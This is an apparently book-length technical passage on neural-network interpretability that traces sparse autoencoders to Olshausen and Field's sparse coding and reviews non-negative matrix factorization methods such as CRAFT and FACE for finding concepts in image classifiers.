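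Experiments that penalize class selectivity cannot easily show whether accuracy depends on neurons that respond to a single feature. Curves occur in photographs of almost everything, so a curve neuron may have a selectivity index near 0, and the penalty would hardly affect it. Dog snouts occur in only some classes, so the penalty would push the network to weaken a snout neuron's preference or raise its baseline. The low-selectivity networks of Leavitt and Morcos may therefore still contain many single-feature neurons, provided that their features are common to many classes.

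Evidence suggests that some of these neurons matter. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita (2018), who found that silencing the neurons most selective for edge orientation reduced accuracy more than silencing less selective ones. According to Amjad and colleagues, this held in early layers, while ablation in deeper layers had little overall effect. The bed neuron that Zhou and colleagues studied also detects an object rather than a class, and removing it reduced accuracy on several classes whose photographs often contain beds.

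Zhou and colleagues also compared the neurons of the AlexNet for Places with 1,198 visual concepts that people had marked in images. The better a neuron matched one of these concepts, the more its removal tended to lower accuracy on the worst-hit class, though this relationship was weaker than the one for class selectivity. They think neurons for visual concepts contribute to many classes. If so, the loss in the worst-hit class would understate their importance.

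*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) proposes a more direct test but does not carry it out. If a network needs neurons that are selective for curves, silencing them should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and silencing the most selective ones should reduce it most. A researcher would also remove a direction that represents curves as a combination of neurons. If that reduces accuracy more than silencing single neurons does, the network relies more on the combination.

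Redundancy could complicate this test as well. Neighbouring curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond to similar orientations, so silencing one may change little. Researchers would probably have to silence the whole family and compare the effect with that of silencing equally active neurons that detect something else.

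## Where does dictionary learning come from?

The dictionary methods that researchers apply to neural networks come from sparse coding, a 1990s model of the visual cortex. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces sparse autoencoders, the most common of these methods today, directly to that work.

Dictionary learning starts with a set of vectors and looks for N directions d₁, …, d_N such that a weighted sum of them approximates each vector x:

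x ≈ z₁d₁ + … + z_N d_N

The weights z₁, …, z_N are the code for x. When a layer's activation vectors are the rows of a table X, their codes are the rows of a table Z, and the directions are the rows of the dictionary D, X ≈ ZD. The method has to find both Z and D from X alone. Many pairs of tables give the same product, so every method needs a constraint to choose between them. Sparse coding requires most of the weights in each code to be zero, while non-negative matrix factorization requires all entries of Z and D to be zero or positive.

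### A model of simple cells

Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex of mammals. Each responds to a small part of the visual field, and prefers edges or bars at a particular angle and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether these properties could follow from a single goal, describing natural scenes with as few active elements as possible. They modelled a patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ with coefficients aᵢ, and minimized

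E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, summed over the pixels. The second penalizes codes that spread their activity over many coefficients. The constant λ determines how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy, and σ sets the scale of the coefficients. For S, Olshausen and Field tried the absolute value |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²), and got similar results.

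Both the coefficients and the patterns are unknown, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Keep the patterns fixed and find the coefficients that minimize E for each patch.
2. Keep the coefficients fixed and change the patterns slightly to reduce the average error.

Olshausen and Field learned a dictionary of 192 patterns from 16×16-pixel patches of ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. They started from random patterns and updated them after every 100 patches. The patterns settled after about 4,000 updates.

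Nearly all of the learned patterns were localized and resembled short pieces of edge at various positions, angles and scales. They matched simple cells approximately. They were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells, and their bandwidth (the range of scales they respond to) was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5. The patterns found by principal components analysis, which looks for orthogonal patterns that capture the most variance, matched them much less closely. Those patterns extended across the whole patch, and most did not resemble the receptive field of any known cell in the cortex.

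The resemblance to simple cells is evidence that a sparse code could explain their responses, but it does not show that the cortex computes one this way. Olshausen and Field also did not account for cells that prefer one direction of motion, or for the more complex responses of neurons further along the visual pathway.

Another of their tests is at least as relevant to work on artificial networks. They built images from known components, such as gratings or small striped patches, with only a few in each image. The algorithm recovered the components, even when they overlapped and were not orthogonal.

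### Why use more elements than dimensions?

A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more elements than the data have dimensions. Olshausen and Field's 1996 dictionary had 192 elements for patches of 16×16 pixels. Each patch has 256 pixels, but Olshausen and Field had filtered out the finest detail, which reduced the number of independent dimensions. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009), in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, estimate that about 100 remain after such filtering, so the dictionary had roughly twice as many elements as dimensions.

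Natural scenes contain many kinds of structure, and a larger dictionary can have a specialized element for each, so it needs fewer elements to represent any one image. Olshausen and colleagues also mention that an overcomplete code can change smoothly when the image shifts slightly and that it tolerates imprecise coefficients.

They also tested how the size of the dictionary affects its contents. With 100 elements, about one per dimension, they obtained the familiar pieces of edge. With ten times as many elements, of which only 1% were active at once, they found three families: contours, round blobs and gratings. The data came from the same kind of photographs, so the difference was due to the size and sparsity they chose. Researchers also choose both settings when they apply dictionary learning to networks, so the number of elements they find is not a count of the network's features.

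### How the penalty chooses between codes

An overcomplete dictionary allows the same vector to be written in several ways, and the penalty determines which one is used. In the earlier example, a layer with two neurons represents dogs by (1, 0), cats by (0, 1) and cars by (0.707, 0.707). The vector (0.707, 0.707) could be a car at strength 1, or a dog and a cat at strength 0.707 each. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, it is 1 for the car and 0.707 + 0.707 = 1.414 for the dog and cat, so the sparse code represents the vector as a car.

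The table compares the cost of the true code with that of the cheapest alternative that gives the same vector:

| What is present, at strength 1 | Activation vector | Cost of the true code | Cost of the cheapest alternative | Does the sparse code get it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1.414 (dog and cat) | Yes |
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.414 (car minus cat) | Yes |
| Dog and car | (1.707, 0.707) | 2 | 2.414 (dog and cat) | Yes |
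| Dog and cat | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.414 (car) | No |

A dog alone gave a linear readout of 0.71 for cars, but in the sparse code the car coefficient is 0 because the dog direction accounts for the whole vector. Olshausen and colleagues describe the same competition in images. A long edge activates a contour element, while a blob element in the same place stays at zero even if it overlaps the edge considerably.

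Because of this competition, a coefficient is not simply a weighted sum of the inputs. Olshausen and Field's longer paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), suggests this could explain why real simple cells are slightly non-linear.

An absolute-value penalty also generally makes active features look weaker than they are. For a car at strength 1, the coefficient a that minimizes (1 − a)² + λa is 1 − λ/2, which is 0.95 when λ = 0.1.

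### When can a sparse code be recovered?

Recovering a code means working out N coefficients from only M activations, where N is larger than M. This is impossible in general, but it can work if three conditions hold:

- Few features are active at once.
- Any small group of dictionary directions is close to orthogonal.
- The layer has enough neurons for the number of active features.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard bound from compressed sensing. If at most K of the N features are active, recovery succeeds with high probability when

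M > C · K · log(N/K)

where C is a constant that depends on the directions. For 8,320 features in the 832 neurons of mixed4e, with 30 active at a time, K · log(N/K) is about 169 (using the natural logarithm). The layer would be wide enough if C were below about 4.9. With 300 active features the figure is about 997, and 832 neurons would be too few even if C were 1.

Random directions usually satisfy the second condition, but a trained network's directions may not, because features that the network uses in similar ways could have similar directions. In the two-neuron example, the car direction has a cosine of 0.707 with both the dog and cat directions, which is why the code fails when a dog and a cat appear together.

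The bound also assumes that the dictionary is known. For a trained network, researchers have to learn the dictionary along with the code, and this joint problem is not convex, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries. Even with a known dictionary, finding the code with the fewest active elements is intractable in the worst case. Penalizing the absolute values of the code's coefficients, instead of counting active elements, makes this search manageable.

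### From images to activations

In Olshausen and Field's model, the images are the data and the sparse coefficients stand for neurons. When researchers apply the method to an artificial network, the neurons' activations are the data, and the sparse coefficients represent features that need not correspond to any neuron.

Olshausen and Field could check their patterns against recordings from simple cells. Nobody has an independent record of a trained network's features, so researchers have to check a dictionary by looking at what activates each element and what happens when they change that element.

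An early application of dictionary learning to learned representations was to word embeddings, which are vectors that a model learns from which words occur near each other. Each word has only one vector, however many meanings it has. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, with weights that reflect how often each sense occurs.

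To test this, they chose random pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one made-up word throughout a corpus, and learned a vector for each made-up word. With ten pairs, these vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted weighted sums. The similarity stayed above 0.7 even when made-up words replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

The senses of "tie" cannot be found from the weighted sum alone, since infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the vector for "tie". Arora and colleagues therefore learned a single dictionary for all words, so that the clothing sense of "tie" had to share an element with words like "jacket". They used about 2,000 elements for vectors of 300 numbers, with at most five elements per word. For "tie", the words nearest to the five elements suggested clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches, electrical wires and opera singers.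 The opera singers are a mistake, and they say such mistakes are common for the fifth element. About 100 of the 2,000 elements seemed to have no meaning.

The vector for "tie" summarizes every use of the word, so it combines senses that rarely occur in the same sentence. An activation vector describes only one input, so its components should be features that are present together. Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, moved from word vectors to activation vectors in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They took the vectors that BERT, a 12-layer language model, computes for each word in its context, pooled them across layers, and learned one dictionary with non-negative coefficients.

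Single dimensions of these vectors had no clear meaning, but many dictionary elements did. Element 30, for example, responded to the word "left". In the lowest layer it did not distinguish between the word's senses, but by layer 4 its strongest responses were all to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". A simple classifier using only this element's coefficient distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%, but it had to label every word, not just "left".

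### The sparse autoencoder

Yun and colleagues solved a separate optimization problem for every vector to find its code. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead uses a small trained network, the encoder, to predict the code in a single step. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used SAEs on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons to learn dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements.

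They had first tried to avoid the problem by training models with sparse activations, but neurons remained polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. In their example, a neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features each predict a different next word. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model is certain in a quarter of cases and has to guess among three words in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The argument concerns cross-entropy loss, which image classifiers normally minimize too. Dictionary learning avoids this problem by decomposing a network that is already trained, with squared error as the loss.

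Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the SAE as follows. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes the coefficient of each element i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder adds up the directions, weighted by these coefficients, and a constant vector b_dec:

x̂ = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights and constants to minimize the average over many activation vectors of

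‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

This objective is the same as Olshausen and Field's with an absolute-value penalty, except for the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of direction i. Without this factor, the SAE could halve every coefficient and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without making the code sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by giving every direction a length of 1. Olshausen and Field also had to control the lengths of their patterns, and adjusted them so that all coefficients had the same variance.

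Each element has two sets of weights, because detecting a feature and reconstructing it are different tasks. In the two-neuron example, the dog direction is (1, 0), but the encoder needs the same weights as the earlier dog detector, (1, −1), to avoid responding to cars.

The main practical advantage is scale. Olshausen and Field used about 400,000 image patches, while Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors. Templeton and colleagues later trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million elements on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 elements were active at a time, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But many elements were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). About 2% of elements were dead in the smallest SAE and 65% in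 the largest, so a dictionary can use far fewer elements than it contains.

### TopK and other variants

The TopK variant replaces the penalty with a fixed limit. The encoder computes a score for every element, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

f(x) = TopK(Wx + b)

With a fixed limit on how many dictionary elements can be active, the loss is just ‖x − x̂‖². It doesn't penalize the size of the coefficients, so it doesn't push them to shrink. Arora and colleagues had used a similar limit of five elements per word. O'Neill and colleagues credit the autoencoder version to Makhzani and Frey (2013), and report that Gao and colleagues (2024) used it to simplify tuning and to reconstruct activations more accurately at a given sparsity.

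TopK keeps an element only if its score is among the k highest. Suppose the encoder in the two-neuron example uses the three feature directions as its weights. A dog at strength 2 then scores 2 for dog, 0 for cat and 1.41 for car. With k = 1, the SAE keeps only the dog score, whatever the dog's strength. With k = 2, it would also keep the false car score. The best k depends on how many features are present, but TopK uses the same k for a patch of empty sky as for a crowded street.

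JumpReLU, another variant, leaves a score unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. With the earlier threshold of 0.75, the car readout gives 1 instead of 0.25 for a car at strength 1, but a dog at strength 2 still activates it.

All of these variants treat each activation vector separately. For images, this means that the SAE's loss does not depend on which positions are next to each other. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that this leads SAEs to split one object among several elements and leave holes in their activation maps. Their alternative divides each code into two parts, one that should resemble the codes of neighbouring positions and one for local details such as boundaries. On artificial data with known features, it improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, a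 vision transformer, its elements matched concepts better, but its reconstructions lost some fine spatial detail.

### What does a single encoder pass lose?

An encoder that computes one weighted sum and one ReLU per element cannot always find the best sparse code, even if the dictionary is perfect. In the two-neuron example, the car element must stay at zero for a dog or a cat of any strength. Since a dog activates only the first neuron and a cat only the second, the element cannot have a positive weight on either neuron. A car, which activates both neurons, therefore cannot activate the element.

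A negative constant helps only within a limited range. For example, the 0.75 threshold misses a car at strength 0.5 and also responds to a strong dog. The sparse code makes neither error. Its car coefficient is 1.414 times the smaller of the two activations, which an encoder with one hidden layer could compute as 1.414 · (neuron 1 − ReLU(neuron 1 − neuron 2)).

The loss of accuracy from replacing a separate optimization with a learned encoder is called the amortization gap. O'Neill and colleagues proved that an SAE with this simple kind of encoder always has this gap if it must handle every possible combination of up to K active features, where K is at least 2. The result holds even when compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. The proof does not show how large the gap is on the combinations that occur in practice.

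To measure the gap between SAEs and ordinary sparse coding, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding produced codes whose correlation with the true ones was over 10% higher than the SAE's. Its dictionary was also about 10% better, so the gap affects the directions as well as the coefficients. When the methods were given the true dictionary, starting with the SAE's codes and then optimizing them for each input worked best. Researchers can do the same with a trained SAE by keeping its decoder and replacing only the encoder. O'Neill and colleagues did not measure the gap for TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

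More accurate codes are not necessarily easier to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues compared an SAE, an encoder with a hidden layer, and an iterative method on activations from GPT-2, a small language model. An AI model described 500 elements from each, and a second copy of the model used the descriptions to predict when each element would activate. The median F1 score for these predictions was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the SAE and the iterative method. O'Neill and colleagues think the iterative method did poorly because they had not optimized it well for this scale, and they cannot yet explain why the encoder with a hidden layer did better.

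Bricken and colleagues suggest that a weak encoder may be an advantage. An iterative method might be "too strong" and recover features that are present in the activations but that the network cannot use. Like an SAE's encoder, the next layer computes weighted sums followed by a ReLU, so it can probably use a feature that an SAE can detect. O'Neill and colleagues consider this restriction too severe, because many layers of computation produced the activations they study. Several later layers could also compute together what a single layer cannot. In the two-neuron example, isolating the car at every strength takes two further layers.

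## What does matrix factorization find in a layer?

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) finds a small set of directions in a layer, many of which correspond to recognizable things such as a gymnast's legs or the blade of a chainsaw. Each direction combines many neurons, so a polysemantic neuron can contribute to several of them. Researchers usually look for 1 to 50 directions at a time, often in images of a single class. These directions summarize what the layer represents in those images but are not a full list of its features.

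### From activations to heat maps

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, set out the procedure for a convolutional layer:

1. Run a set of images through the network and record the activation vector at every position.
2. Stack these vectors as the rows of a table X. The layer mixed4d of InceptionV1 has 528 neurons on a 14×14 grid, so 100 images give 19,600 rows and 528 columns.
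3. Choose the number of dictionary elements, k, also called the rank. Find two tables without negative entries, Z with k columns and D with k rows, that minimize ‖X − ZD‖².
4. Read each row of D as a direction. Cut each column of Z into one piece per image and arrange each piece on the 14×14 grid, which gives a heat map of where that element is active.

NMF suits layers that end in a ReLU because their activations are never negative. Its elements tend to be parts because the non-negativity constraint only lets them add activation, so one element can't cancel what another adds in the wrong place. An element for a whole body would cause errors wherever only a leg is visible, while separate elements for legs and torso can add up to a body when both are present.

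As in sparse coding, the algorithm usually starts from a guess and improves the two tables in turn, and the result can depend on that guess.

### A worked example

Suppose neuron 1 responds to cats and cars, neuron 2 only to cats, and neuron 3 only to cars. The table shows their activations at four positions, along with the coefficients that NMF finds with two elements:

| Position | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Coefficient of element 1 | Coefficient of element 2 |
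|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The elements are (1, 2, 0), which stands for cats, and (1, 0, 2), which stands for cars. Position D contains both, so its activations are the sum (1, 2, 0) + (1, 0, 2) = (2, 2, 2). Neuron 1 is polysemantic, but each element has one meaning.

Principal components analysis (PCA) gives the smallest squared error for a given number of directions. With two directions it also reproduces this table exactly, but the directions are (0.53, 0.81, 0.24) and (0.23, −0.42, 0.88). To describe the cat at position A, PCA takes 4.31 times the first and subtracts 1.20 times the second. The first direction adds 1.05 to the car neuron, and the second removes it. Collins and colleagues point out that such cancellation makes individual components hard to interpret.

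In this example, NMF has only one exact solution, apart from the order and scale of the elements, but other data can allow more than one. If the only activation vectors were (3, 4, 2) and (3, 2, 4), every position would contain both a cat and a car in different proportions. NMF could then return either the cat and car elements or the two mixtures as elements. Both solutions have zero error, so minimizing the error does not favor the cleaner cat and car elements.

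### Groups of neurons in one image

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used NMF to make a layer's response to a single image small enough for a person to understand. One image produces 103,488 activations in mixed4d. NMF with six elements, which the article calls neuron groups, reduces these activations to six heat maps of 196 positions each and six directions of 528 weights each. Feature visualization then gives a picture of what each group detects.

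A notebook for Lucid, the software library behind these visualizations, applies this to a photograph of a dog and a cat. It also estimates how much each group raises or lowers two class scores, by multiplying the group's activations by the gradient of the score:

| Group, from left to right in the photograph | Effect on "Labrador retriever" | Effect on "tiger cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.7 | −0.5 |
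| 2 | +3.8 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| 4 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| 5 | −0.5 | +1.2 |
| 6 | −2.1 | +0.8 |

Groups 1 and 2 are evidence for the Labrador, while groups 5 and 6 are evidence for the cat and against the Labrador. These are linear estimates, so removing a group could change the scores by different amounts.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that groups from NMF seemed "more independent and semantically meaningful" than groups found without the non-negativity constraint, but offers no measurement. It also warns that the groups describe only the image they come from, so each new image needs its own factorization. The groups are therefore useful for explaining one classification, but they don't provide a single set of features for describing the whole layer across images.

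### Object parts across several images

Collins and colleagues factored several images together, so that the same element could appear in all of them. They mostly used the last convolutional layer of VGG-19. In photographs of a gymnast, a factorization with one element covered most of the body. With two elements, it separated the midsection from the limbs, and with three, it also separated the arms from the legs. A fourth element picked out the balance beam. The method also worked on image sets showing pyramids and the Taj Mahal, neither of which is an ImageNet class, and one set had only five images.

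To measure how well the heat maps matched the labelled objects, they turned the maps into outlines and computed their intersection over union with the objects. The table gives the scores in per cent for one element. The second column adds a step that sharpens the outlines using the original image. The last column shows the best result among up to three earlier methods built for this task.

| Image set | NMF | NMF with sharper outlines | Best earlier method |
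|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 65 | 76 | 75 |
| Taj Mahal | 41 | 51 | 91 |
| Pyramids | 57 | 70 | 57 |
| Gymnast | 43 | 52 | 94 |
| Statue of Liberty | 49 | 62 | 94 |

These results are comparable to those of the earlier methods only for the elephants and the pyramids, though Collins and colleagues call the results as a whole comparable. Part of the gap may come from how they drew the outlines. They marked the strongest quarter of all heat-map pixels in a set, whatever the object's size, so an object that fills an eighth of the pixels can score at most 50%.

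The method did better at drawing boxes around objects in PASCAL VOC. With sharpened heat maps, the box was approximately right for 43.5% of images, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method. The method's rate ranged from 75% for cats to 8% for chairs.

Three to five elements matched the labelled parts best, but the right number depended on what counted as a part. With three elements for motorbikes, one covered the top of the wheels and another the bottom, which the labels treat as one part. With four, an element for people appeared, because 60% of the motorbike photographs include a person. Scores varied when Collins and colleagues repeated the factorization from different starting guesses, and were clearly lower for ResNet-101 than for the VGG networks.

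These heat maps are good evidence that the activations distinguish heads from legs. But a layer can contain information that later layers don't use, so the heat maps don't show that the network uses these parts to classify the image.

### NMF, PCA and clustering compared

One way to test whether the elements contain what the network uses is to replace X with ZD and let the network finish its computation. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, did this in the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50. Only averaging and a weighted sum follow this stage, so the score for a class is

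score = b + Σⱼ z̄ⱼ (dⱼ · w) + r

where z̄ⱼ is the average of element j's heat map, dⱼ is its direction, w contains the class's weights for the neurons, b is a constant, and r is the part of the score that the factorization misses. Each element thus has a fixed weight for the class, dⱼ · w. In the worked example, a class with neuron weights (1, −1, 2) gives the cat element a weight of −1 and the car element a weight of 5. The weight of 1 on the polysemantic neuron would not have shown that cats count against this class.

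Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with PCA and with k-means clustering, a factorization in which each position belongs to exactly one cluster. With k-means, position D in the example would have to go in the cat cluster, the car cluster, or a separate cluster for the combination. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) describes all three methods as forms of dictionary learning. K-means gives the sparsest codes, PCA gives dense ones, and NMF lies in between.

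They fitted a separate dictionary to each class, with 5 to 50 elements. Using the reconstructed activations changed the network's predictions least with PCA and most with k-means. NMF was close to PCA, though the gap widened as they added elements. With 30 or more elements, accuracy fell by 2–5% for both NMF and PCA.

They also tested interpretability on 157 people. Each participant saw an image with one highlighted element and had to choose the matching element from five sets of examples, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

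| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three settings, but significantly better than k-means only for Inception V3. On ImageNet, participants' own descriptions of the elements agreed about equally well for all three methods. The study supports NMF as a compromise that preserves predictions nearly as well as PCA and is at least as interpretable as clustering. However, every highlighted image came from the 10% that activated the element most strongly, so the test does not cover weaker activations, where a second meaning might appear.

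The number of elements matters more for NMF than for PCA. When Zhang and colleagues increased it, PCA kept its existing directions and added new ones, whereas NMF found a new set. An element from a ten-element factorization may therefore have no counterpart in a fifteen-element one. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) calls this number the most important setting in NMF.

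### From elements to explanations of a class

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, developed the method further to explain why a network assigns images to a class:

1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, whether or not it is right.
2. Cut them into crops, enlarge each crop to the network's input size, and average every neuron's activation over positions. Each row of X now describes one crop.
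3. Factor X with 25 elements.
4. Measure how much each element affects the class score.
5. If an element is hard to interpret, take the 10% of crops with its largest coefficients and factor their activations in an earlier layer.

Including misclassified images makes it possible to study mistakes. For example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT attributed this mainly to elements for dirt and for ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow. For the class "chain saw", the most important elements seemed to be two parts of the saw, the engine and the blade, along with human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

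Fel and colleagues prefer crops partly because they think factoring individual positions treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. But NMF isn't given the image position of each row of X, so this can happen only if the network produces different activation vectors for the two patches.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each element's coefficient by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, reconstructs the activations and records the class score y. The importance of element i is its total Sobol index, the share of the variation in y that remains on average when all the other random numbers are fixed:

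Sᵢ = E[Var(y | all M except Mᵢ)] / Var(y)

If y = 2M₁ + M₂, the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. If y = M₁M₂, so that each element matters only when the other is present, both indices are 4/7. They add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both. Fel and colleagues tested the ranking on 100,000 images by removing elements in order of importance. The class score fell faster than with a ranking based on gradients, so the index was better at identifying the elements the network relies on.

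The coefficients alone don't show which pixels activated an element. CRAFT finds them by differentiating through the NMF solution, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change that element's coefficient. The result is a heat map for each element.

In one study, people saw a network's predictions with explanations and then predicted its output on new images. The table gives their accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations, so 1 means the explanations didn't help. ACE is an earlier method that clusters image segments.

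| Task | CRAFT | ACE | Best ordinary heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves of different plant families | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

CRAFT was clearly better on the first task, but only slightly better than ordinary heat maps on the second. On the third, participants did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation. The features that separate the two foxes may be hard to recognize from a set of crops.

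The evidence for splitting elements in earlier layers is also mixed. Participants had to find the one crop out of five that did not belong. Using the smaller elements raised accuracy from 61% to 67% among 37 laypeople, but the rise from 70% to 75% among 36 machine learning experts could have been chance. When participants saw a crop next to the original element and the smaller one, they chose the smaller one about three quarters of the time. This is encouraging for splitting elements that mix several things, but people may also prefer a narrower category because its examples look more alike.

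Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the solution may not be unique. They are somewhat reassured that the results of their importance tests vary little between runs. But those tests measure how quickly the class score changes, and two different dictionaries could give similar curves.

### When a good reconstruction changes the prediction

NMF counts equal errors the same in every neuron, but their effect on the classifier depends on the neuron's weights. An error of 0.1 doesn't change a class's score if the class has a weight of 0 on that neuron, but with a weight of 30 it changes the score by 3, which multiplies the odds of the class by about 20.

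Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found large effects of this kind. They selected images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For images of trains, only 40% of the predictions were still correct. Their own method, FACE, adds a penalty to the NMF objective:

½‖X − ZD‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p contains the class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations, and q contains those it computes from the reconstruction. The KL divergence is 0 if p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight λ sets how much the KL divergence counts relative to the reconstruction error.

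For ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes, the methods with the better reconstructions changed the predictions more:

| Method | Mean squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 |

FACE also had a lower divergence than both other methods on two more datasets and on a second network, MobileNetV2. The penalty may not be responsible, though. When Bhusal and colleagues varied λ on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 at every value from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ and higher at every larger value. A weight of 10⁻²⁵ is practically no penalty, so the improvement on ImageNet probably comes from something else, such as the initialization or the optimizer. The penalty may matter more on CelebA, a dataset of faces on which they trained networks with only four classes. They used λ = 10⁵ there in follow-up tests, and FACE's divergence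 for ResNet-34 was 0.021, compared with 0.110 for CRAFT.

Matching the network's predictions can also change which elements seem important. For faces the network labels as grey-haired, the top element in CRAFT shows hair, while the top one in FACE shows facial features. Bhusal and colleagues consider the FACE explanation more faithful, but did not test whether it helps people understand the network better.

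### Comparing the elements of two networks

In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) used CRAFT's factorization to find features that one network has and another lacks. They extracted ten elements per class from the first network, then trained a linear model to predict each element's coefficients from the second network's activations. A low correlation between predicted and actual coefficients suggests that the second network does not represent the feature, at least not linearly in that layer.

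They first tried this on a feature they had planted themselves. They trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of birds and added a small pink square to 70% of the images of one species, the common eider. They trained a second ResNet-18 with the square added at random to half the images of every species, so it carried no information about the species. NMF found an element for the pink square in the first network, and the second network's activations could not predict that element. The two networks agreed closely on other elements.

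This is one of the few tests of NMF on a trained classifier in which researchers knew what feature to look for. The pink square is an easy case because it looks like nothing else in the photographs and is strong evidence for a single class. Real differences between models are harder to verify. For example, Kondapaneni and colleagues found an element in ResNet-50 for hands lifting a barbell, but they could not predict this element well from a small vision transformer. The transformer's closest match responded too strongly to weights without people.

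### Can NMF recover superposed features?

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, a dictionary with 25 elements cannot contain them all. Adding elements to NMF does not solve this, because once there are as many elements as neurons, each element can be a single neuron, with Z a copy of X. This solution has zero error, so minimizing the error does not favor more meaningful elements.

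NMF has the same problem in the earlier example with two neurons and three features. Even with the directions for dogs, cats and cars, it can represent a car either as a car or as a dog plus a cat, because both are exact. Plain NMF lacks the penalty by which sparse coding selects the car, so any sparsity in its codes comes only from the non-negativity constraint.

The non-negativity constraint also rules out directions with negative weights. If a feature lowers the activation of a neuron that something else has raised, no NMF element can represent that effect. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) relaxes the constraint for language models, requiring only one of the two tables to be non-negative.

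Fitting a separate dictionary to each class eases the shortage of elements, because images of one class probably contain fewer features than the whole dataset. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes an interactive tool that shows the most important elements for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet. At 25 elements per class, this would give 25,000 elements, about twelve times the number of neurons in the last stage of ResNet-50. But they would belong to 1,000 separate dictionaries, so fur could appear as a slightly different direction for each of the 120 dog breeds, and nothing in the method would identify these directions as the same feature.

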